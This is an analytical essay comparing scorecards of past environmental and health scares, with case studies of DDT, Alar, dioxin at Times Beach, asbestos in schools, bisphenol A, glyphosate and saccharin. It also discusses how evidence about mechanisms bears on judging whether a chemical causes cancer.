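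The published criteria partly support Cox. Hansen and Tickner require a hazard and an exposure for a risk to be real, but they don't say how large the exposure must be. In 1990 inspectors found traces of benzene in Perrier water, and the company withdrew its bottles worldwide. The FDA estimated that drinking about half a litre a day for many years would raise a person's lifetime risk of cancer by one in a million. Benzene is a hazard and people drank it, so Perrier is among the 28 real risks. Monosodium glutamate is also on the list, despite the lack of good evidence against it.

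The definition also excludes much of what critics complained about. Hansen and colleagues describe two worries about precaution, that governments will regulate risks that don't exist and that they will over-regulate minor ones. Only the first can count as a false positive. Wildavsky often concluded that a risk was negligible, and such a case would not count even if he was right.

Hansen and colleagues replied to Cox in the same issue of the journal. In their 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that the scoring is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently. They say they made the method as open as possible so that others could repeat it, and that the large number of cases makes them confident of the main result.

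Their table lets readers check how much the dispute matters. If seven of the 28 risks it counts as real were in fact false alarms, the false share of the decided cases would rise from 13 to 34 percent. Cox would need twelve false alarms among the 28 to bring the share to half, which looks implausible because about fifteen are well established, including air pollution, aflatoxins (poisons made by mould), PCBs, formaldehyde, mercury in fish, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. So Hansen and Tickner are right that most of the complaints that can be settled were mistaken. But a list of complaints cannot support their further conclusion that the fear of false positives is misplaced.

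### Twenty-six alarms, all false

Green and Armstrong collected their cases to predict what would become of the alarm about global warming. In their method, which they call structured analogies, experts suggest similar past situations and the researchers look up how each one ended. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011, unpublished manuscript) reports that the search produced 71 proposals, of which 26 met three criteria: the alarm predicted that human effects on the physical environment would cause a human catastrophe; experts, politicians and the media endorsed it; and people called for strong action.

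Green and Armstrong scored the alarms themselves, working separately. They rated each forecast +1 if it was accurate, 0 if there was little or no effect, and −1 if events went the other way. No forecast got +1. Governments had acted in 23 of the cases, and Green and Armstrong judged that the action did harm in 20 of them and good in none. Armstrong presented these results to a congressional committee in March 2011. The written testimony, *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011), calls them preliminary and says they will change as other people, especially experts on each subject, score the cases. The 2014 version has the same totals.

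The criteria favour false alarms, because a forecast of catastrophe is more likely to fail than a warning that a product will injure some of its users. None of the 26 cases resembles thalidomide or benzene. The researchers also asked for past "alarms", a word people seldom use for a danger that everyone now accepts.

Even so, the 26 cases include leaded petrol and asbestos, two of the best-documented hazards of the twentieth century. Green and Armstrong write that there is "no scientific evidence" that lead from vehicle exhaust caused harm in practice. This was already wrong when they wrote it, nine years after Lanphear's pooled study of lead exposure and children's IQ.

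Green and Armstrong accept that people who worked with some kinds of asbestos got more lung cancer, but they score a later claim, that tiny exposures would kill millions of people in the general population. Almost any true warning has some exaggerated version, and a judge who scores that version can count the true warning as a false alarm.

Here are the cases on which the two scorecards differ most clearly.

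| Subject | Hansen and Tickner | Why Green and Armstrong score it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | Real risk | Knowledge is poor, and the sea gives off far more chlorine |
| Radon gas in homes | Real risk | Better studies found a small effect or none |
| Mercury in fish | Real risk | The "safe" level was much too low |
| Second-hand smoke | Real risk for lung cancer | Proper studies found no serious harm |
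| Mad cow disease | Undecided | Deaths never exceeded 28 a year |
| Electrical wiring | Undecided | Thousands of studies found no effect |

Green and Armstrong are probably closer to the truth on wiring, but they are plainly wrong on ozone, because rain washes most of the sea's chlorine out of the air as salt, whereas CFCs last long enough to reach the ozone layer. On mercury, PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011) repeats the verdict and adds that the warning led mothers and children to avoid a healthy food. That is a reasonable objection to the advice, but it has no bearing on whether mercury can damage a developing brain.

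In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, checked the two cases he knew about. He had worked on radon in the 1990s and had followed the debate about power lines. Green and Armstrong had given both forecasts −1. Gelman thought the score for power lines should be 0, because the consensus was that they had no effect on cancer. A score of −1 for radon would mean that the gas saves lives, which only a minority of researchers believe. Gelman also doubted that advising people to test their homes for radon had been harmful, since most observers would say it saved lives at a reasonable cost.

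A reader called Phil replied that radon should get +1, because the best studies found more lung cancer at about the level where the government advises people to act. Another reader noticed that none of the 26 forecasts had scored +1. Gelman checked only two cases, but he chose them because he was familiar with them, not because they looked wrong, and he disputed the accuracy score on both.

Gelman liked the general approach but questioned the comparison with climate change. Radon and power lines could harm only a limited number of people, whereas the feared effects of global warming include flooding whole regions. In 2014, Green and Armstrong published their own forecast that global temperatures would stay within half a degree Celsius of the 2013 average for the rest of the century. By NASA's figures, 2024 was about 0.6 degrees warmer than 2013.

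### Verdicts that age

A scorecard compiled in 1960 would probably have marked Yandell Henderson's warning about leaded petrol as false, because nobody had yet shown that the petrol harmed the public. Slow harms take a long time to show, so early scores tend to underestimate a product's harm.

Entry 75 in Hansen and Tickner's table, "Teflon causes health problems in humans", is a more recent example. The American Council on Science and Health had put it among the ten most unfounded scares of 2004. Hansen and Tickner left it undecided, and in 2023 IARC placed PFOA, a chemical that manufacturers had used to make Teflon, in Group 1. That classification counts against the Council's verdict, and "undecided" was the wiser answer. But the entry still can't be reclassified as a real risk, because it could refer to PFOA in drinking water or to the finished coating on a frying pan, and the evidence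 against the first is much stronger.

Other undecided cases have moved towards "false". Hansen and Tickner classed mobile phones as undecided, partly because few people in the studies had used one for more than ten years. Researchers now have much longer records, and a WHO-commissioned review concluded in 2024 that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

A product can also turn out to be harmful in a way the original warning did not mention. People first feared that silicone breast implants caused diseases of the immune system, but large studies did not support this. Regulators later linked implants, mainly those with a textured surface, to a rare lymphoma. A scorecard with one line for "breast implants" has no good way to record both findings.

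### Harms that never came

The prevention paradox affects all of these lists, since most of the warnings on them led somebody to act. Nitrites in cured meat, for example, prevent botulism, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can form nitrosamines, which cause cancer in animals. The US government decided against a ban, but in 1978 it ordered meat companies to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C, or a similar compound, that blocks the reaction. Within a year after government monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines, and the nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell by about four-fifths. The American Council on Science and Health still lists the episode as an unfounded scare, but the cleaner bacon of the 1990s is not evidence that bacon was safe before the changes.

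The acid rain case has the same problem. Green and Armstrong describe the Clean Air Act as costly and still in force. Largely because of the act, American power plants have cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by more than 90 percent since 1990, so the health of the forests today is weak evidence of what would have happened without the law.

The paradox explains only part of the result with mad cow disease. Beef did infect people, as warned. Green and Armstrong cite a forecast that the human form of the disease would kill 10 million people by 2010, but it killed about 180 people in Britain. The government had banned the riskiest offal from human food in 1989 and later slaughtered millions of cattle, which must have prevented some deaths. The forecast was still wrong, because people had already eaten meat from several hundred thousand infected animals before the ban. If the disease had passed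 to people as easily as the worst forecasts assumed, that exposure alone would have killed far more of them.

The paradox can also make a false alarm look like a success. About 40 million of some 200 million Americans had received the swine flu vaccine when officials stopped the programme, and the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The vaccine therefore can't explain why the pandemic never came. If every country had vaccinated everyone that autumn, historians might well have credited the campaign with preventing a pandemic.

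## Chemicals whose warnings were partly right

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists dioxin, asbestos in schools and the apple spray Alar among the cancer scares of the 1980s and says they all "fell apart". Defenders of the warnings are equally sure that they were right. In *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real*, a 1996 article for a journalism review, Negin called Alar a potent carcinogen whose risks far outweighed its benefits.

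Both sides have good evidence because they are mostly judging different claims. Much of the disagreement disappears if one asks separately whether the substance can do harm, whether it was doing harm at the exposure levels of the time, and whether the remedy was worth its cost. Separating these questions helps less with bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists still disagree about how to interpret the experiments.

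### DDT

Peregrine falcons declined steeply across the northern hemisphere in the 1950s and 1960s. Derek Ratcliffe, a British biologist, noticed that their eggs sometimes broke before hatching. According to Patuxent Research Notes' *DDE and birds of prey*, he gathered eggs from nests and museums and in 1967 plotted their shell thickness from about 1900 onwards. The shells had become thinner in the late 1940s, soon after DDT came into wide use.

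Researchers then fed captive kestrels DDE, the substance DDT turns into in the body. The more DDE the birds ate, the thinner their eggshells were, and shell thickness varied with the amount of DDE in the egg in the same way as in wild kestrels. This is very strong evidence that DDE thins eggshells, although Reason, a libertarian magazine, called the eggshell research a "bandwagon". According to *DDE-induced eggshell thinning* (1993), a memoir of the research, scientists had established the link by the start of the 1970s.

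The evidence on human cancer is weaker. In 2015 IARC classified DDT as "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2A), based on limited human evidence. Most studies of adult women have found no link with breast cancer, but exposure early in life may matter more. Barbara Cohn and colleagues in California tested blood that pregnant women had given in the 1960s. The daughters of the women with the most DDT in their blood had nearly four times the usual odds of breast cancer by age 52. That result rests on just over 100 cases, and few other researchers have blood samples old enough to check it.

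Critics also blame the campaign against DDT for millions of malaria deaths. The American ban of 1972 applied to farming but not to disease control, and a global treaty of 2001 still allows spraying against malaria. Carson did not ask for an end to such spraying, but warned that overuse would breed resistant insects. Some governments did stop using DDT, however. South Africa switched to other insecticides in 1996, and a mosquito that could survive them returned. Reported malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to over 60,000 in 2000, though heavy rain and drug resistance contributed. The government brought DDT back that year and introduced a better drug soon afterwards, and cases fell sharply. Banning DDT on farms made sense, but ending its use inside houses was sometimes a serious mistake.

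### Alar on apples

Growers sprayed apples with daminozide, sold as Alar, to stop the fruit dropping early, improve its colour and make it keep longer. Some of the chemical turns into UDMH, especially when processors heat the apples for juice or sauce. In February 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, published a report on pesticides in children's food, and a television programme broadcast the report's warning about Alar to about 40 million viewers.

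The risk estimates circulating that month differed enormously. Of the four below, the highest and lowest come from the Los Angeles Times' *Preschoolers Face 'Intolerable Risk' From Pesticides, Group Says* (1989), and the other two come from HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, which defends the campaigners.

| Source of the estimate | Exposure | Extra cancers per million people |
| --- | --- | --- |
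| NRDC | Preschool years, children who consume a lot of apple juice and sauce | about 910 |
| NRDC | Preschool years, all children | about 250 |
| EPA | Whole lifetime, average American | 45 |
| California's food department | Its own analysis of daminozide | under 0.2 |

The two middle figures cover different periods, one about six years and the other a lifetime, though HuffPost's contributor called them "remarkably similar". The EPA also gave risks by age in its May 1989 notice: 5.2 per million for a year's exposure as an infant who isn't breastfed, and 1.7 per million for each year after that up to the age of six. That comes to about 14 per million by a child's sixth birthday, so NRDC's figure was about eighteen times the EPA's. The EPA said one reason was that NRDC had used older experiments that outside reviewers had rejected. NRDC did have a more recent survey of what children ate.

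The EPA's figure was itself an upper bound. It came from mice that drank water with 80 parts per million of UDMH for a year. Blood-vessel tumours appeared in the livers of 11 of 53 males and 8 of 51 females, and in none of the undosed mice. From this the agency calculated a potency of 0.88 per milligram per kilogram a day and multiplied it by the average American's intake:

0.88 × 0.000047 = 41 cancers per million people

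It added 8 per million for UDMH that forms inside the body. Uniroyal, which made Alar, had objected that doses above 20 parts per million would threaten the mice's lives. The finished study largely confirmed this. In *Daminozide*, a 1991 review for a joint UN and WHO panel on pesticide residues, Caroldi reports that 98 percent of the males on the top dose died before the two years ended, compared with 70 percent of the undosed males.

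UDMH also caused tumours at doses that did not poison the animals. Female mice got more lung tumours at 20 parts per million, and female rats got liver tumours at 50. Rats on the lowest dose, 0.09 milligrams per kilogram a day, had no excess tumours. That dose was about 1,900 times the average American's intake and 220 times that of the infants with the highest average exposure. The EPA's upper bound implied about 300 eventual cancers among the country's 22 million preschoolers, compared with NRDC's estimate of 4,700 to 6,000, and the true number may well have been zero.

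Taking Alar off food was still reasonable. The EPA put the net cost to society at $18 million to $81 million, and thought that many of the chemical's benefits affected only how the crop looked. At the upper bound of the risk estimate, a ban would have prevented about 175 cancers a year. If the cost recurred every year, that is $100,000 to $460,000 per cancer prevented, and still under $5 million if the true risk was a tenth as high. Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for use on food that June. The panic was harder to justify. It cost Washington State's apple industry $130 million, according to the University of Washington Magazine's *Risky business*. David Eaton, a toxicologist quoted there, thought juice from treated apples was about as dangerous as chlorinated tap water.

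### Dioxin at Times Beach

Dioxins are by-products of making some herbicides and of bleaching paper with chlorine. In 1971 a waste hauler in Missouri mixed dioxin-laden waste with oil and sprayed it on roads and horse arenas to keep the dust down. At one stable more than 50 horses died, and the owner's young daughter went to hospital with a severely inflamed bladder. In 1982 federal investigators found very high dioxin levels in the town of Times Beach. A flood then drove the residents from their homes. The government bought the town for about $30 million, and more than 2,000 people left permanently.

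Vernon Houk, one of the officials who had recommended the buyout, announced in 1991 that it had been a mistake. Newspapers then reported that dioxin was no more dangerous than a week of sunbathing, a comparison devised by a *New York Times* reporter. Monks (1993), in *See No Evil*, found that other officials disagreed with Houk. Barry Johnson, whose agency decided when to move people away from contamination, said the agency would do exactly the same again.

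Later reviews supported the claim that dioxin is hazardous. *When the Facts Get in the Way* (Monks, 1994) reported that the EPA had concluded in a 1994 draft that dioxin probably causes cancer in people, and in 1997 IARC classified the most toxic dioxin as a human carcinogen (Group 1). But the human evidence came mainly from factory workers with far more dioxin in their blood than the general public. After a chemical plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin in 1976, researchers found more blood and lymph cancers in the worst-hit zones but no clear rise in cancer deaths overall. The classification therefore doesn't show whether the people of Times Beach were in much danger.

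By a rough calculation, the buyout was worth the money if it cut each resident's chance of an early death by at least one in 400. It cost about $15,000 a resident, and US agencies would later spend about $6 million to prevent one death. A reduction of one in 400 would mean five fewer early deaths among 2,000 people. Some 400 of them would die of cancer anyway, so no study of the town could have detected the difference. Nobody has shown that the risk was that high, or ruled it out. The calculation also leaves out harm to the immune system. John Graham, a Harvard risk analyst whom sceptics liked to cite, told Monks that dioxin's cancer risk might have been overestimated but that its effect on immunity was worse than people had thought.

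### Asbestos in school buildings

Serious critics of the campaign against asbestos in American schools accepted that asbestos had killed large numbers of workers, but they disputed how much of it children breathed. Builders had put asbestos into insulation, ceilings and floor tiles, where most of it stays unless somebody disturbs it.

In 1991 an expert panel of the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and industry fund jointly, collected the measurements. It took 0.0005 fibres per millilitre of air as the typical level in schools that contained asbestos, and estimated how many cancer deaths different exposures would eventually cause.

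| Exposure | Fibres per millilitre | Deaths per million people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pupil, ages 5 to 18 | 0.0005 | 6 |
| Worker under modern limits, 20 years | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Worker in the dusty conditions of the past, 20 years | 10 | 200,000 |

If all of the country's roughly 45 million pupils had attended such schools, about 270 would eventually have died as a result. A 1986 federal law on asbestos in schools didn't require removal, but many districts removed their asbestos anyway, at a cost that FEE, a free-market foundation, puts at several billion dollars a year. That is a lot of money for the number of deaths involved. One year's spending of $3 billion works out at about $11 million for each of the 270 deaths, even if removal prevented all of them. Later pupils would have benefited too, which lowers the figure. But careless removal releases fibres that would otherwise have stayed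 in place, and by 1991 the EPA was advising that removal was often not the best course.

Children have longer than adults to develop mesothelioma. Britain's committee on carcinogens estimated in 2013 that a child first exposed at five has about three and a half times the lifetime risk of an adult first exposed at 25. Estimates like the institute's already allow for this. The remaining dispute is mostly about the danger to caretakers and electricians, who drill into asbestos, and to pupils in buildings where it is crumbling. The sensible way to protect them is to seal, label and repair the asbestos, and to remove it where that fails.

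### Bisphenol A

Manufacturers have used bisphenol A (BPA) for decades to make hard plastics and the linings of food cans. It weakly mimics the hormone oestrogen, and large doses harm reproduction in animals. The dispute is about whether the traces that get into food are harmful.

EFSA sets a tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can take in every day for life without appreciable risk. In 2015 it cut this limit for BPA from 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 4, according to BeverageDaily's *'Bisphenol A in food is a health risk'* (2023). In 2023 it cut the limit again to 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower. Britain's Committee on Toxicity (2023) noted that average consumers of every age would exceed the new limit by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

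EFSA based its limit on a very sensitive effect. When pregnant mice swallowed BPA, their young had more of a type of immune cell that promotes inflammation. EFSA took the dose that went with a 40 percent rise in those cells, converted it to a human equivalent of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram, and divided by 50 for safety. The BfR, Germany's risk-assessment institute, doubted that such a rise is harmful or that it would happen in people, and proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times higher than EFSA's. According to the BfR, the European Union's medicines agency, the EMA, made essentially the same criticisms. European agencies are therefore far apart, though the gap between EFSA and the Americans is much wider.

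The US EPA's 1988 reference dose for BPA is 50 micrograms, 250,000 times EFSA's limit. The FDA, which regulates food packaging, concluded in 2014 that BPA was safe at the levels in food. It relied mainly on large rodent studies that followed standard test rules, in which doses up to 5 milligrams per kilogram caused no clear toxicity. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)* (2023) explains that EFSA used a protocol, fixed in advance, that also admitted studies that didn't follow those rules. University laboratories do most of these studies, often looking for subtler changes in fewer animals.

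A joint American project tried to settle the disagreement by having government and university scientists study rats from the same experiment. In 2018 they still interpreted the results differently. Some of the rats on the lowest dose had more breast tumours, but rats on higher doses did not. The FDA's scientists took this as a sign that the increase was due to chance. Many of the university scientists replied that hormones can act more strongly at low doses than at high ones.

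Scoring the claims separately can't settle the disagreement over bisphenol A (BPA), which is about what counts as harm and whether a larger dose must do more of it. The European Union nevertheless banned BPA in most food packaging from January 2025, with time for manufacturers to adapt. Whether the ban helps depends on what replaces BPA. Many "BPA-free" products contained bisphenol S, a closely related chemical with similar effects on hormones.

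### Glyphosate

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup, is the most widely used weedkiller in the world. In 2015 IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2A), citing limited evidence of non-Hodgkin lymphoma in people, sufficient evidence of cancer in animals and strong evidence that it can damage DNA. The EPA and EFSA disagree with that classification.

IARC judges hazard and regulators judge risk, but this only partly explains their disagreement over glyphosate, because the EPA's verdict that it is "not likely" to cause cancer in people also contradicts IARC on the hazard. The two agencies also used different evidence. IARC considered only public studies, and gave weight to tests of commercial weedkillers, whose other ingredients may be more toxic than glyphosate. The EPA relied more on manufacturers' tests, which were mostly of pure glyphosate and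 mostly negative. In the same animal studies, IARC saw rising trends in rare tumours, while the EPA thought the tumours were inconsistent or confined to very high doses.

The human evidence is mixed. The best study followed 54,000 American pesticide applicators, most of them farmers, and found no more lymphoma among the 45,000 who had used glyphosate than among those who hadn't. In 2019 Luoping Zhang and colleagues pooled that study with five others, concentrating on the heaviest users, and found a 41 percent higher risk. About 2 percent of Americans develop the disease in their lifetime, so if the pooled figure is right, heavy use raises the chance to nearly 3 percent. That would matter a lot to people who spray for a living, but it is very weak evidence about residues in bread, where the doses are far lower. In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute in Italy reported leukaemia and other tumours in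 rats at doses as low as the European Union's acceptable daily intake for people. Scientists elsewhere have questioned some of the institute's earlier diagnoses, so another laboratory needs to repeat the experiment.

A jury awarded $1.25 million to John Durnell, who sprayed Roundup in the parks of a St Louis neighbourhood for more than 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, because the label carried no cancer warning. On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two, without deciding whether glyphosate causes cancer. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that federal pesticide law bars claims over a missing cancer warning once the EPA has approved a label without one.

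Whitehurst (2026) reports in *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller* that lawsuits over Roundup's design may still go ahead. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, had already set aside $16 billion for settlements, and in 2026 it proposed another settlement of $7.25 billion. Neither sum is evidence of whether Roundup causes cancer, since a company may settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of thousands of trials.

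Glyphosate's defenders also point to what farmers would use instead. The Breakthrough Institute's *Supreme Court Ruling Helps Preserve Farmers' Access to Glyphosate* (2026) argues that the alternatives cost more and do more harm. Some are certainly worse. A mouthful of the weedkiller paraquat, for example, can kill. But this is an argument against a ban, and Durnell had asked for a warning. A label that tells users to wear gloves costs very little, and would be worth having even if there were only a small chance that IARC is right.

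### The six cases compared

| Subject | Can it do harm? | Was it doing harm at the exposures in dispute? | Was the remedy worth its cost? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDT | Yes | Birds, yes; people, unproven | On farms, yes; in malaria control, sometimes no |
| Alar | Yes, in rodents | Very little, if any | Probably |
| Dioxin at Times Beach | Yes | Unknown | Unclear |
| Asbestos in schools | Yes | Very little, except where people disturbed it | Repair, yes; wholesale removal, no |
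| Bisphenol A | Yes, at high doses | Disputed | Depends on the substitute |
| Glyphosate | Disputed | Heavy users, disputed; shoppers, very unlikely | A label, probably; a ban, probably not |

The first claim holds in five of the six cases, so it doesn't help distinguish them. When campaigners prove that a substance is a carcinogen, their better-informed critics would usually concede the point, and critics who deny it are usually wrong. Most of the real disagreement is about the claims in the second column. However, this section includes only cases with mixed verdicts, so it can't show how common this pattern is.

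The most common fault in these warnings was to assume that a real hazard also applied at low doses. This explains nearly all of the exaggeration about asbestos in schools, much of the exaggeration about Alar, and the fear of glyphosate in food. It may also explain the Times Beach case. It does not explain the bisphenol A case, because EFSA's argument starts from an effect seen at very low doses.

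DDT is the only case that comes close to campaigners presenting harm to wildlife as harm to people, and even there Carson openly claimed that it harmed both. The damage to falcons was reason enough to stop using DDT on farms, but it didn't show whether families in malarial districts should have it sprayed on their walls.

People on both sides often judged a remedy without asking what would replace the chemical. South Africa replaced DDT with insecticides that one local mosquito species could survive, can makers could replace bisphenol A with a closely related chemical, and school districts removed asbestos they could have sealed. But most growers could do without Alar, so the ban was defensible even though the risk was tiny.

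## Whether knowing the mechanism predicts the verdict

An association between a chemical and a disease is more convincing if someone can explain how the chemical causes the disease, but scientists disagree about how much more. Havender and Whelan (1982), in *Cancer's Uncertainties and Public Policy*, list a logical mechanism among five signs that an association is causal, and think the case for regulating a chemical is weaker when fewer of them apply. (Elizabeth Whelan ran the American Council on Science and Health, which published the list of 27 scares.) Others reply that biologists may take decades to find a mechanism, and that people die in the meantime.

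### Hill's nine viewpoints

Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, made the classic case against waiting in *The Environment and Disease* (1965). He suggested nine ways to look at an association before calling it causal.

| Viewpoint | What to ask |
| --- | --- |
| Strength | How much more common is the disease among exposed people? |
| Consistency | Have different researchers found the link in different ways and places? |
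| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one disease, or one group of workers? |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more disease? |
| Plausibility | Does known biology offer a mechanism? |
| Coherence | Does a causal link fit the known facts about the disease? |
| Experiment | Does the disease become rarer when the exposure stops? |
| Analogy | Does something similar do similar harm? |

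Hill thought a plausible mechanism was helpful but said it was something "we cannot demand", because what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. For example, lice carry typhus, but a nineteenth-century essayist mocked the idea that a passenger on an emigrant ship could catch it from vermin.

Hill's best example was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with a fraction of one. Deaths from other causes were about normal, and all the extra cancers were among men who worked on the chemical processes. The refinery had changed its methods in 1923, and no man who started after that year had developed nasal cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, and no animal experiment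 had supported the link until shortly before Hill wrote. Even so, Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to call the evidence proof of a grave hazard.

Hill said that none of his nine viewpoints could settle whether a link is causal and that none was indispensable, though people often call them "criteria". Later writers usually treat temporality as indispensable, because a cause can't come after its effect. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* (2026) does the same.

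Hill also wanted the standard of proof to depend on how harmful a mistake would be, much as the rule p × L > C does. He thought slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness and fair evidence might justify changing an industrial oil, but only very strong evidence would justify telling people to stop smoking or give up fats and sugar. The morning-sickness example turned out badly. In 1983 the maker of Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, withdrew it after lawsuits claimed that it caused birth defects. Large studies found no such effect, and more women went to hospital with severe vomiting after the withdrawal. Hill thought doctors would rightly be quick to suspect other drugs in pregnancy after thalidomide, but that analogy probably made the claim against Bendectin seem stronger than it was.

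### Correlation plus mechanism

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a stricter standard in 2007. They argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires showing both that the cause and effect are correlated, after allowing for confounders, and that some mechanism links them and can explain the correlation.

Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, lists a dozen explanations for a correlation other than causation, including chance, confounding, and researchers measuring so many outcomes that one is bound to match. Two things can also rise together for unrelated reasons, as diagnoses of coeliac disease and HIV infections once did. Even a genuine correlation may therefore not be causal, so some further evidence is needed to rule out the other explanations.

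The thesis requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details, and Williamson accepts that studies of patients can supply some of that evidence. Hill's nickel refinery case might well meet this requirement. Williamson also separates establishing a claim from acting on it, and agrees that a government may reasonably take a cheap precaution before anyone has established the claim.

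Some philosophers reply that one kind of evidence can be enough if it is good. Many doctors go further in practice. Evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on systematic reviews of trials, ranks types of evidence, and one American training chart that Williamson reproduces puts animal and laboratory research below "opinions". That seems too low. Williamson gives the example of mobile phones, where two large data sets linked the heaviest use to certain cancers. IARC judged the evidence for a mechanism weak and did not treat the link as established. The reassuring review that WHO later commissioned suggests IARC was right to be cautious.

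### How IARC moves a chemical up or down

IARC organises mechanism evidence around ten "key characteristics of carcinogens", which Martyn Smith and colleagues published in 2016 after looking at what known human carcinogens do. *Lack of Genotoxic and Carcinogenic Potential for Nonsugar Sweeteners* (Marchitti, Boon and colleagues, 2025) lists them. A carcinogen may react with DNA directly or after the body has converted it, damage genes, hinder DNA repair, or change which genes are active. It may cause oxidative stress or chronic inflammation, or weaken the immune system. It may also act through hormone receptors and similar receptors, make cells immortal, or alter how cells divide, die and get their nutrients.

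Strong evidence of these characteristics in exposed people helped move PFOA, a chemical once used to make Teflon, into Group 1. The evidence that it causes cancer in people was limited, but it caused cancer in animals, and exposed people showed weakened immunity and changes in gene activity.

Evidence about mechanism can also lower a chemical's classification if it shows that tumours in animals arise in a way that would not happen in people. The cranberry weedkiller went down to Group 3 partly for this reason.

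The characteristics are a checklist for reviewers and predict cancer poorly on their own. Marchitti and colleagues, one of whom works for the American Beverage Association, point out that oxidative stress is not unique to cancer, which the list's creators had also said. In 2017 a group that included Louis Anthony Cox, the critic of Hansen and Tickner's scorecard, used automated laboratory tests for seven of the characteristics to predict which chemicals the EPA considered carcinogenic, and did no better than chance. Those tests were only one source of evidence, and IARC's panels also use studies of exposed people, but the result is a good reason not to judge a chemical carcinogenic just because it shows a few of the characteristics in laboratory tests.

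### Saccharin

Saccharin, the oldest artificial sweetener, is the best-known case in which evidence about mechanism overturned a warning. By 1977 it was the only calorie-free sweetener on sale in the United States. The Delaney clause of 1958 required the FDA to ban any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, regardless of dose or benefits.

Early experiments that fed saccharin to rats found little, but they exposed only one generation. In three later experiments, laboratories also fed it to the mothers, so the young were exposed from conception until death. *Cancer Testing Technology and Saccharin* (1977), a report for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, describes the results. In a Wisconsin experiment, 7 of the 15 males that lived for at least 18 months on a diet of 5 percent saccharin had malignant bladder tumours, compared with none of the 12 undosed males and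 none of the 20 females on the same dose. A Canadian experiment confirmed the excess, and in March 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin.

A diet of 5 percent saccharin is equivalent to about 800 diet drinks a day, and many people found the proposed ban absurd. The Office of Technology Assessment defended the tests and concluded that saccharin was a potential cause of cancer in people, though one of the weakest carcinogens ever detected in rats. Because so many people used it, some estimates reached several thousand cancer cases a year. According to Havender and Whelan, the FDA estimated about 1,200 bladder cancers a year. Congress blocked the ban that November and required a label stating that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals.

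Anyone who dismissed the saccharin warning in 1977 because the tumours were peculiar to rats made a lucky guess. Scientists were already looking for a reason why the rat results might not apply to people, but they had not found one. A National Academy of Sciences committee suggested that an impurity in the saccharin, bladder stones or parasites might have caused the tumours. The Canadian experiment ruled out the impurity, because rats fed purer saccharin still got tumours and rats fed the impurity did not. Nobody found parasites. In one experiment two-thirds of the treated males examined at 12 months had stones, but a pathologist who reviewed the records found no tumours in the rats with stones. The Office of Technology Assessment also commissioned twelve quick tests for genetic damage. Of the ten that laboratories finished in time, three were weakly positive and seven negative.

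Samuel Cohen of the University of Nebraska and other researchers worked out the likely mechanism over the next two decades. Rat urine, especially in males, is concentrated and full of protein. Large doses of sodium saccharin cause calcium phosphate in the urine to come out of solution as tiny particles. These injure the bladder lining, the surviving cells divide to repair it, and some eventually form tumours. Human urine contains far less protein and does not form the particles.

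This explanation could be tested. If the sodium salt was disturbing the urine, other sodium salts should do the same, and large doses of sodium ascorbate, a form of vitamin C, did. Making the urine more acidic should protect the rats, and it did. The effect should also disappear at lower doses. *Safety and efficacy of sodium saccharin when used as a feed flavour* (2018) reports a two-generation study of six doses in which rats fed 1 percent saccharin showed no relevant harm, while those fed 3 percent or more were visibly unwell.

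Researchers also gave saccharin to 20 monkeys for up to 24 years and saw no bladder damage. This evidence is weakened by the low dose, which was about a hundredth of what the rats got per unit of body weight.

Studies of people had been reassuring for some time. British consumption of saccharin rose sharply during the Second World War without any matching rise in deaths from bladder cancer. Among British diabetics, who used a lot of it, four died of bladder cancer, compared with 5.8 expected from national rates. In 1980 the US National Cancer Institute compared 3,000 patients with bladder cancer to 5,800 other people and found no overall increase in risk among users of sweeteners, though it found an increase in a few subgroups. The mechanism helped overturn the warning by explaining why the results in rats and people differed, which allowed reviewers to trust the human studies.

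Even so, delisting was slow. The US National Toxicology Program had listed saccharin as an anticipated human carcinogen since 1981. After the program changed its rules to allow evidence about mechanism, an industry group asked it to reconsider the listing. NIH's *Panel Recommends that Saccharin Remain on U.S. List of Carcinogens* (1997) reports that two internal reviews voted 7–3 and 6–2 to remove saccharin, but an outside panel then voted 4–3 to keep it. Some panel members were surprised that the rats' doses were less extreme than the "ten thousand cans" of popular legend, and some would not conclude that people differed from rats.

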